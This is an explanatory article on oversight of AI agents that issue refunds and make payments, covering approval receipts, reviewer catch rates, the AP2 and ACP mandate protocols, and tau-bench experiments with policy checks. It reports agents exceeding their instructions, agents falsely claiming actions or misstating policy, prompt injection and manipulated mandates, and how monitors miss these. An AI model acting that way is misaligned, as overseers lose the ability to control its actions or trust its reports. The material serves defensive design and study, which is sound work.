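Organizations that issue payment cards to staff also have to deal with split transactions. *Split Purchases*, part of the US Army's purchase-card rules, prohibits intentionally breaking up a known requirement to stay under a limit. UNC Charlotte's *Can I split a purchasing card transaction* also prohibits splitting a purchase across days or cards. Software can't easily detect intent, but it can add up amounts. If *T* is the total the shop has already refunded or reserved on an order, the layer should hold a new refund of *x* whenever *T* + *x* > 100. It would allow a first refund of $60, because 0 + 60 = 60, and hold a second, because 60 + 60 = 120. By then the first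 $60 has gone, but the employee can see both requests together.

A total for each order doesn't catch every split, so the shop needs others. The limits here are examples.

| Total | Example limit | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | $100 | Two $60 refunds on order 4417 |
| Per customer, over 30 days | $150 | $60 refunds on three orders |
| Per receiving account, over 30 days | $150 | $60 refunds to one bank account from three customer logins |
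| All of the agent's refunds in a day | $2,000 | Small refunds to many different customers |

The limits should apply over rolling periods. If the customer total restarted on the first of each month, someone could collect $150 on 30 November and another $150 the next day. Arcjet suggests limiting the number of refunds, and its sample code gives each user five, refilled at five an hour. That stops a program stuck in a loop, but five $100 refunds still total $500, so the amount refunded needs its own limit.

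Checking these totals will also hold up some honest requests, such as three returns after Christmas. The Army's rules treat needs that arise separately as separate purchases, unless the cardholder saves them up and buys once a day. A reviewer can similarly distinguish two faults that a customer reports weeks apart from one fault split into two claims.

### What an approval covers

Suppose an employee approves a $120 refund to the card that paid for order 4417. The customer then writes that the card has expired and gives a bank account number. The agent changes the destination and submits the refund with the approval attached. If the approval records only a "yes" and the order number, the money goes to an account that nobody reviewed.

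An approval should name the exact action, amount, recipient, expiry time and approver, and changing any of these should void it. Even a change that looks harmless, such as a smaller amount, should void the approval so that the software never has to determine which changes matter.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, specifies an approval of this kind:

1. A program writes the proposed action as a structured record, with its type, amount, recipient and proposer, and computes a hash of it.
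2. The approver's device displays the action from that same record.
3. The approver signs the hash together with the version of the policy, the system that will act on the approval, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. Before paying, the payment system recomputes the hash, checks the signature, confirms that the proposer is not an approver, and uses up the approval.

If the agent has swapped the card for a bank account, the hashes differ and the payment system rejects the request. In the draft's example, a $2.4 million transfer needs two approvals, and each expires after 15 minutes. An approval given under one version of a policy isn't valid under another, so tightening the refund rules at noon would void any unused approvals from the morning.

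The document is an individual Internet-Draft. Schrock wants it adopted as a standard, but no standards group has taken it on, and version 12 expires on 17 February 2027. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops the format, and its reference software doesn't yet include three required features.

A signed receipt doesn't prove that the approver understood the action. Schrock says the gravest risk is that someone signs one action while believing it is another, for example because the screen shows the wrong details. For the largest payments, the draft requires a second display that the operator of the approval software doesn't control. The receipt also can't prevent collusion or stop one person who holds two approver identities. It blocks a payment only if the payment system, or a program in front of it, checks the approval first.

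The agent may attach a reason of up to 280 characters to its request. The approver's screen must mark this text as unverified, because a customer's message could have influenced it, and the policy engine may not relax any rule because of it.

For $120 refunds, a small shop probably needs only the stored approvals that Arcjet recommends, provided the agent can't write to the table that holds them. Arcjet warns against relying instead on a "confirm: true" field in the tool call, because the model can fill that in itself.

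AI reviewers also need approvals that name the exact action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that replaces human approvals in the company's coding agent. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated an earlier or vaguer consent as covering the new action.

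### How well people review agents' requests

Three experiments from 2026 measured something close to *d*. None involved shop employees reviewing refunds, so their numbers are only a rough guide.

In the largest study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about 83% of testers did not refuse the command even early in a session. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a $4 review breaks even at $588.

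The automated check, which Anthropic sells, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so careful employees may do better than they did. Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe.

The information on the reviewer's screen seems to matter a great deal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices.

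| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, so most of the gain came from showing more facts. The fullest display took 17 seconds longer than the short description, or about 14 cents of an employee's time, and led employees to refuse more good requests. If 5% of refunds are wrong and each wrong refusal costs $10, the extra information would pay for itself on refunds above about $45. In the headphone shop, the screen could show "this is the second refund on this order and brings the total to $120".

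The volunteers probably did better than a shop's reviewers would, because bad requests are much rarer at work than the one in two in the study. The reported overall effect also depends on software that can miss violations. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, compared with 39.6% for people who had set rules in advance. The rules group blocked fewer mostly because they had chosen "ask me" and then approved the agent's requests. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison a little.

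In a third group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task, and people approved 46% of the seven. So cutting the requests from 18 to 10 did not make people visibly more careful, though 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, may explain some of these approvals. But a participant who approved the lounge pass may simply have wanted it, and we can't tell from the experiments which reason applies.

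*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked an explanation of what the command would do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) cite usage data showing that experienced users of a coding agent approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A shop should therefore not raise an agent's limit merely because employees approved its last hundred requests.

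### Fewer approvals, or a person in every money decision

The argument for fewer approvals is that reviewers have limited attention. Schrock recommends keeping human approval for rare, high-risk actions and managing volume with limits and lists of permitted actions. Arcjet warns that putting harmless order lookups in the approval queue teaches reviewers to approve requests without checking them. GAO's standard also describes automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error.

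Larger decisions may also get more attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, although some probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, describes designs that ask for one decision on a whole plan. The shop could have a manager approve a week's sale once instead of approving 50 price changes separately, as long as the layer checks every change against the approved plan.

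There is also a good case for having a person approve every payment. Asking about each action gave the best protection in Yan's experiment. A shop with a new agent doesn't know *p* yet, so it can't calculate a sensible limit. A person who sees every refund can also notice that thirty customers reported the same fault in one morning. A limit on individual refunds wouldn't reveal that pattern. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

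The cost of review depends on how carefully people look. Suppose the shop handles 200 refunds a day, averaging $50, and 5% of them are wrong. Careful reviews at $4 each would cost $800 a day and, if they caught 80% of the wrong refunds, save $400. Glancing at each refund for 15 seconds would cost $25 a day and save $68, even at the 13.6% catch rate from the coding experiment. Quick reviews can therefore save more than they cost, unless the habit makes employees careless with large refunds too.

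The shop can reasonably compromise by reviewing every refund during a new agent's first weeks, using the results to estimate *p*, and then setting a limit. After that, it should keep reviewing a random sample of refunds below the limit, because fraudsters will target those. It can estimate *d* by planting requests that it knows are wrong and that can't pay out. Schrock recommends running a similar drill with the approvers' consent and tracking how fast they approve and how often they refuse. If employees catch 20 of 50 planted requests, *d* is 0.4 and the break-even is $200. The shop could raise its limit to match, but improving the approval screen and sharing the queue among more people would probably work better.

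## Orders and payments under signed instructions

When a buyer's agent places an order, the shop receives only a message from a program. The buyer may have asked for something different, or may not know that the agent is shopping at all. The shop can check a mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what the buyer authorized. The signing software uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

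Google published a specification for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes while the buyer is away. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys. A working group there, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, will develop it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). AP2 still has a pre-release version number, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The current version has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate instead of the "intent" and "cart" mandates that articles from 2025 often describe.

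### What the buyer signs and what the agent presents

The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and the agent shows it to the firms that handle the payment. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet found, and a closed mandate authorizes one particular checkout.

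If the buyer is present, the buyer approves the closed mandates directly, much as in an ordinary online purchase. The harder case is a buyer who has left. Suppose Ben wants headphones and lets his own shopping agent buy them. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows Ben the drafts. He confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both. Each one includes the agent's public key, so another program can't use a copy.
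3. Ben leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the seller returns a signed checkout listing the items and the total.
4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate and signs it with its own key. Both contain a hash of the seller's checkout, so neither works for a different order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies Ben's payment details, such as a digital wallet. The firm checks them and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
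6. The agent sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to the seller. The seller makes its own checks and asks its payment processor for the money. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller must verify in step 6 that the signatures form a chain from Ben's open mandate to this order, that the hash matches the checkout the seller signed, and that the order stays within every limit in the open checkout mandate. Ordinary code has to make these checks, because AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that any agent could be an attacker. If the seller's program doesn't recognize a limit, it must count that limit as failed.

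The bank that issued Ben's card has a smaller role. Under AP2, the credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network verify the payment mandate. The issuer approves or declines the payment as it would any other, and it can ask Ben to confirm through its usual security step. It may also receive the payment mandate, but AP2 doesn't specify what it should verify. Merchants, issuers and networks don't yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, is asking for comments on a draft framework meant to give them access to that information.

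How much a mandate proves also depends on whose key signed it. Under one option, the software signs with a credential that an outside organization issued to Ben. Under the other, the company that provides the agent signs on his behalf after showing him the draft, and the seller has to trust that the company obtained his consent. AP2 also lets one company provide the agent, the trusted surface and the payment credentials. If that company makes a mistake or acts dishonestly, the checks on Ben's side may all fail together, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

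### A $130 limit and a $135 order

Suppose Ben's mandates allow his agent to buy one pair of headphones from the headphone shop for up to $130, until Friday. On Friday morning, the agent submits an order for the $120 headphones plus $15 shipping.

| Check | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The signatures are valid and the agent's key matches | Shop and credential provider | Pass |
| Ben named this shop | Shop and credential provider | Pass |
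| The mandates match the shop's signed checkout | Shop and its processor | Pass |
| Ben's list includes this product | Shop | Depends on which models the mandate lists |
| The deadline has not passed | Shop and credential provider | Depends on the exact time in the mandate |
| The total is no more than $130 | Credential provider | Fail, because the total is $135 |

The price check fails because AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies that the limit applies to the final amount, which is $120 + $15 = $135. The credential provider therefore issues no token, and the order stops. The shop's own checks could all pass, since the standard limits in a checkout mandate cover sellers and products but not prices. Hiding the limit from the shop helps Ben, because a shop that knew it could raise its price to $130. However, AP2 lets a shop act as its own payment processor, and such a shop could see the limit.

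Ben may have meant $130 for the headphones, plus shipping. AP2's standard limits can't express that. His agent could have proposed a maximum of $145 to leave room for shipping, but that would also allow a $145 pair with free shipping. AP2 lets developers define custom limits, such as one on the price before shipping. Any firm that doesn't support a custom limit has to refuse the order, so the limit is useful only once most firms support it.

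"Until Friday" needs the same care because software stores an expiry as an exact moment. Somebody has to choose whether that moment is the start or the end of Friday, and in which time zone. If the mandate has an expiry but no separate limit on the payment date, the agent could place the order on Friday and schedule the payment for the following week.

AP2 matches products by their ID numbers. If Ben approved the black headphones and the agent chose the white ones, the order would fail unless the mandate listed both. Every item in the checkout must also match an item in the mandate. An otherwise valid order could therefore fail if the shop enters shipping as a separate product or adds a free cable.

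After the refusal, the agent receives a signed receipt with an error and may try again under the same open mandates. If it finds shipping for $10, the total is exactly $130 and the payment passes. Otherwise, it can ask Ben to approve the $135 checkout himself. It must not submit a second order until it has received the rejection of the first, because otherwise both could go through.

The amount limit takes whole cents, so $130 is written as 13000, but one example on AP2's page gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 130.00 would produce a mandate that a strict program would reject and a less strict one would read as $1.30.

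### Two other protocols

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) standardizes how an agent opens a checkout session, changes the items, chooses a delivery option, pays or cancels. The agent pays with a token limited by amount, currency, expiry and merchant, according to ACP's *Documentation*. A token limited to $130 would not pay for Ben's $135 order. These limits restrict how the seller can use the payment details. An AP2 checkout mandate also gives the seller a signed record of which products Ben allowed. ACP's *Delegate payment* requires each token request to include at least one risk signal to help detect fraud. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its payment company then process the order like any other. Any agent can call an ACP checkout, so each seller still needs its own rule for which agents to accept.

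Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the exchange of product and checkout data between an agent and a seller, which AP2 leaves out, and specifies where the two AP2 mandates go in those messages. UCP requires the checkout mandate to contain the seller's full response, including the seller's signature, so the signature from the buyer's side also covers the seller's. If Ben later insists that the price was $110, both sides can consult the same signed text. UCP also requires the data to be in one standard format before hashing, because even an extra space would change the hash.

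### What the card networks ask of agent providers

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agentic payments on 18 April 2026. According to a legal article on Mondaq, Visa requires a company whose agents place orders for users to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction. For Ben's purchase, stating the $130 limit in the agent's instructions would probably not be enough, because the company has to enforce the limit. Following these rules protects the company from network fines but doesn't settle who bears the loss from a disputed purchase.

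Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance, although Mondaq lists specific duties only for Visa. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, an open format for a tamper-resistant record of what a consumer authorized an agent to do. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, Mastercard plans to build the format into Agent Pay, its service for agents' purchases. When the buyer is away, the record is meant to help a merchant decide whether to ask for confirmation. Publishing the format doesn't oblige every agent provider to use it, so a seller can't yet assume that an agent's Mastercard payment will include this record.

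Visa also offers ways to recognize agents. Its Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets approved agents send merchants signed messages, which Visa says help merchants distinguish them from malicious bots. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified. These measures identify the agent, but a verified agent can still exceed Ben's limit. Merchants and payment companies are still testing how to recognize and process agents' orders. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that more than 140 participants joined the latest phase of Visa's testing programme, after more than 175 card issuers in an earlier phase. One participant, the payment company Worldline, completed live purchases by agents in several European markets in the summer of 2026.

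### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a text and that the text hasn't changed, but not that the agent chose well. The 65-watt charger in the *RAILS* example passed every check. Mondaq gives a similar case, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user may argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition, and a signature can't settle that dispute.

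The seller's signature shows only that the shop offered these headphones at this price. The shop may still have miscounted its stock or misplaced a decimal point in the price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats the signature as a commitment to fulfill the order, so a shop should check its current stock and prices before it signs and again before it takes payment.

A vague instruction causes trouble before the buyer signs. If Ben asks for "good headphones for running", his agent has to turn that into a list of product IDs for him to sign. He sees the product names on the screen, and his signature covers everything on the list, even if some of the products are bad for running. If the list has twelve models, he may approve it without reading it, as tired reviewers do with refunds. AP2 requires the agent to tell the buyer what it understood and get the buyer's approval. It also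 lets a seller bring the buyer back to confirm if the seller isn't sure it can meet the request, for example because the buyer didn't name a specific product. Mondaq recommends stating in advance how much discretion the agent has over anything the user didn't specify.

In a dispute, the two mandates and their receipts can show what Ben approved and what the shop agreed to sell. AP2 leaves others to decide how to use that evidence and how long to keep it.

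### Replay and manipulated choices

Replay means reusing a genuine authorization that should have worked only once. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026) found that AP2 at the time gave mandates signatures and expiry times but didn't require firms to accept each mandate only once. AP2 also didn't strictly require firms to confirm, at the moment of payment, that the money was going to the intended seller.

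Version 0.2 of AP2 ties each closed mandate to one checkout and adds defenses against replay. But it relies mainly on the shopping agent's own software to avoid signing two orders under the same open mandate. Payment firms may reject overlapping orders but aren't required to. Since AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, a credential provider would be wise to block overlapping orders itself, with the kind of atomic reservation that prevents double refunds. It needs such reservations anyway for mandates that allow repeat purchases within a budget.

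*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough analysis of version 0.2, focuses on what happens before anyone signs. It lists 48 threats and rates eight of them high-risk in at least one of five typical set-ups. Aviv and colleagues concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker who manipulates the information the agent relies on can get it to prepare a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. They demonstrated all eight high-risk threats, along with ways to reduce them, on a test system they built because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. There is no data on how often these attacks would succeed against a real payment firm.

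Narrow limits reduce the damage a manipulated agent can do. Ben's mandates would still restrict his agent to the listed headphones, one shop and $130, so it could overpay by about $10 or choose the worst model on the list. A mandate for "anything from any seller up to $1,000" would put the whole $1,000 at risk.

Researchers are also checking whether other protocols have similar weaknesses. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the written specifications of four protocols, including AP2 and ACP, and notes that the failure patterns it studies also occur in older payment systems. Aviv and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Hu and Rong found that no protocol fully ensures both that an authorization stays intact and that someone is accountable for the final payment.

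### How much buying people will delegate

Few people say they would let an agent buy things without asking them first. In a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, which Mastercard's May 2026 report *The race for intent, consent & control* credits to the consulting firm Accenture, only 9% were open to "autonomous purchasing". Mastercard describes this as AI that "purchases independently with guardrails set by the consumer". It also cites a Gartner survey in which one in ten were willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously, and its own research, in which over two thirds of consumers did not yet trust agentic AI. It gives no sample size alongside either figure. Mastercard has an interest in these results because it sells payment services for agents and argues that a lack of trust is holding the market back.

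With 26,000 respondents, the 9% would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points if the sample were random. The wording matters more than random error, because "guardrails" could mean a limit of $15 a month for coffee or $1,000 for flights, and respondents may have imagined very different things. Someone who rejects "autonomous purchasing" in general might still let an agent reorder coffee.

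The answers also can't show what limits people would set, how carefully they would read a mandate before signing it, or whether they would stop after one bad purchase. What people say about control is a poor guide to how they will use it, as the "ask me" choices in Yan's experiment showed.

Figures on actual purchases are a little more informative. Mastercard puts agents' share of global online shopping at about 0.4% of purchases and 0.2% of their value, so the average purchase through an agent is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. This is consistent with people delegating small purchases first. However, the figures may include orders that a person approved at the end, and low use may be due more to shops than to buyers. Mastercard cites a survey in which 83% of brands were not ready for payments by agents. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025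 and had scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few users completed a purchase.

Signed mandates record the limits that buyers actually set, so credential providers could soon have better evidence than any survey of how much authority people delegate when their own money is at stake. Sellers could see this too if the providers published typical limits and how often buyers cancelled a mandate early.

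## Experiments on customer-service agents with and without a check

In 2026, several groups tested agents with and without an authority check on the same simulated customers, mostly using tasks from τ-bench ("tau-bench") or its successors.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as an exchange, a refund or a different flight. The agent under test has a written policy and tools that read and change a database of orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the task's author marked as correct. In some tasks the policy forbids what the customer wants, and the agent passes only if it doesn't make the forbidden change.

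The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added telecom support tasks in which the customer has to carry out some of the steps. Barres, who co-wrote τ²-bench, dates the release of τ³-bench to March 2026. τ³-bench adds spoken conversations, and its publisher, Sierra, also corrected many of the older tasks.

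An agent may handle the same request differently each time, so researchers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, its score for that task, called pass^*k*, is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). This is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* all succeeded. Three successes in four runs give 3/4 = 75% for *k* = 1, 3/6 = 50% for *k* = 2, and 0 for *k* = 4. The score for *k* = 4 matters to a shop because thousands of customers will make the same few requests, and an agent that succeeds three times in four will fail many of those customers.

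Simulated customers have no money at stake, so they can't show how often real ones would lie, complain or give up. The mix of requests is also artificial. The customer wants something forbidden in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which is probably far more often than in most shops. A shop therefore can't convert a τ-bench score into dollars lost.

### When the policy is only in the agent's instructions

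The simplest arrangement is to put the policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran all the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench this way, four times for each model.

| Model | Airline, average run | Airline, all four runs | Retail, average run | Retail, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
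| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 64.0% | 88.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 34.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 74.6% |

These scores are out of date because newer models have superseded all three models, along with every other model in this section's experiments. Palumbo and colleagues left out the telecom tasks because agents had nearly solved them, with the best result on the public leaderboard above 98%.

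*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separated the airline tasks that require a refusal from those that require a change to a booking. GPT-5.4 passed all four runs on 18 of the 24 refusal tasks, but on only 5 of the 26 change tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 23 and 13, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 18 and 6. The agents failed customers who qualified for a change much more often than they gave in to customers who didn't. To fix the more common failure, a check would have to tell the agent what to do next as well as block actions.

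Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested older models in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* and found that persuasive customers can make agents break the rules more often.

### The right outcome with steps skipped

A correct database doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. If the headphone shop's agent refunds the right order without confirming who is asking, the order entry looks the same as it would if the agent had confirmed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" and measure how common it is.

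Three models ran on τ-bench, and GPT-5 read every transcript. It judged whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether the agent told the truth about the policy, the customer's data and its own actions. It also judged whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A run counted as clean only if it passed on every point.

| Model | Retail runs with the right outcome | Retail runs that were also clean |
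|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Across retail and airline tasks, between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. Mistral's model ranked above Kimi's on outcomes but below it on clean runs.

A success counts as corrupt whether the agent wrongly told a customer that a fee is non-refundable or cancelled a booking against policy. In the airline runs, 24% to 35% of the errors behind corrupt successes, depending on the model, were actions that broke policy. Most of the rest were things the agent said or failed to do. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then never made the tool call, and Mistral's model got refund sums wrong. A check on tool calls can't detect a false statement or a missing call, so it would not have prevented most of these errors.

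The authors reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with it on about 94%. That review can't show how many violations the judge missed. They also found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

### When the policy has two readings

Some apparent violations are disagreements about what the policy means. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (September 2026), Cao found 17 passages in the τ²-bench airline and retail policies that a competent employee could read in more than one way.

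For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger change cabin. It doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. An agent could cite the policy to justify either agreeing or refusing, but τ²-bench accepts only one answer. A shop has the same problem if it refuses refunds on sale items but allows any item to be exchanged, because a customer could exchange a sale item for a full-price one and then ask for a refund.

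These passages affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on those seven and 65% on the others, while the two weaker models scored only about five points lower on the seven. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were just harder, the strongest model's success rate should have dropped least. This argument is plausible but rests on 28 runs per model. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a university leaderboard, warns of other known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

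τ³-bench revised all seven tasks but left the policy as it was. For two tasks that turn on the upgrade question, it now gives opposite answers. A sentence in the policy would have settled the question for every future task, and a shop should fix its own policy in the same way before it blames the agent or writes a rule for the admission layer.

None of the retail tasks was affected, although the retail policy also has gaps. Cao attributes this to 32 checks built into the retail tools. Once an agent has modified an order, for instance, the order is no longer "pending" and the tools reject further changes. According to the airline's policy, its software does not check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. Two domains are too few to prove the explanation, but it affects how to read every retail result below, because a retail agent "without a check" is still subject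 to quite strict checks in the tools.

### One refund, checked by code and by a model

The experiments compare two main ways to build a check. One turns the policy into code, and the other asks a second language model to read the policy and the conversation.

Suppose Ben complains that his $60 speaker crackles. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and its agent must offer a replacement first and get the customer's agreement before it refunds anything. In a rule language such as Datalog, where ":-" means "if", part of this policy could look like this:

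```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), DaysSinceDelivery(a, n), n > 30.
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not CustomerAgreed(a).
```

The speaker arrived ten days ago. The agent offers a refund or a replacement, and Ben replies, "Yes, it still crackles, but I'd rather have a new one." The agent misreads this and proposes a $60 refund. The code checks the delivery date and finds that the first rule doesn't apply. The second rule depends on a program that decides whether Ben agreed. If that program searches his last message for words such as "yes", it finds one, and the refund goes through.

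A second model reads the whole conversation, marks the condition "customer agreed to a refund" as not met, blocks the call and instructs the agent to arrange a replacement.

Suppose the speaker arrived 40 days ago, but Ben says it came last week and clearly agrees to a refund. The code reads the real date and denies the refund every time. The second model should also block the refund, because no tool result confirms what Ben said, but it may approve it based on the agent's statement that the order is inside the return window.

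### Rules compiled into code

ToolGuard generates a short Python program for each tool that can change something. The program checks the relevant policy rules one by one, looks up records as needed, and stops the call with a fixed error message at the first rule the call breaks. A person first has to check which parts of the policy apply to which tool.

Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard on the airline tasks as a rival to their own design, so an independent test would be useful. The share of tasks passed in all four runs rose from 46% to 52% with GPT-5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell because ToolGuard's programs stopped so many legitimate changes. The programs could not read the chat in this test, although *PolicyGuide*, a later paper from the same team, describes ToolGuard as able to use the conversation.

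Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE (originally PCAS, a "policy compiler"), compiles policies into Datalog. It records each message, tool call and result, and which of these could have influenced others. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates the rules against that record. A rule can therefore require an approval earlier in the same session, or deny an email that draws on both a secret file and a stranger's document. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission.

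The agents' instructions included the written policy in both conditions, and one condition added the compiled rules. With the rules added, the share of airline tasks passed in all four runs rose from 58% to 67%, averaged over the three models, and the retail share rose from 72% to 75%. Nearly all of the airline gain came from model-task pairs in which the system blocked at least one call. That is good evidence that the blocks caused the improvement and that agents often recovered after being told why a call had failed. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 34% to 62% on airline tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best airline score without the check, fell from 76% to 68%, a difference of four tasks out of 50 that may be chance.

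In a separate test on prompt injection, a repeated reminder of the user's request held the attack success rate to 14.1%, and adding compiled rules cut it to 0.9%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A shop would have to decide whether its losses from attacks justify completing that much less legitimate work.

The rules apply only to actions that pass through the system, and they may be incomplete if a language model wrote them from the policy and left out a clause.

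### A second model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard, the design by Kang and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. The software lets the agent read records freely but intercepts any call that would change one.
2. A second model receives the proposed call, the full policy, the conversation so far and a checklist for that tool.
3. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, and then passes or blocks the call.
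4. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing.

A language model writes the checklist in advance. By the authors' count, the airline checklist covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, covered eight partly, and missed one. It also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. The second model always receives the original policy as well, which limits the harm from such errors but doesn't rule it out.

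The check raised the share of airline tasks passed in all four runs from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each case, the reviewer used the same model as the agent. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, the share was only 50%, so an independent reviewer seems to help even when it uses the same model as the agent.

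With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every run of the 24 refusal tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of forbidden requests, a perfect score on 24 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. On tasks where the customer qualified for a change, GPT-5.4 and Gemini completed no more than they had without the check, and Sonnet completed only two more.

The retail result matters more for a shop. On the retail tasks, PolicyGuard raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.6% to 60.5%, a gain of one task out of 114. The gain was probably small in large part because the retail tools have their own checks, which leave fewer violations to prevent.

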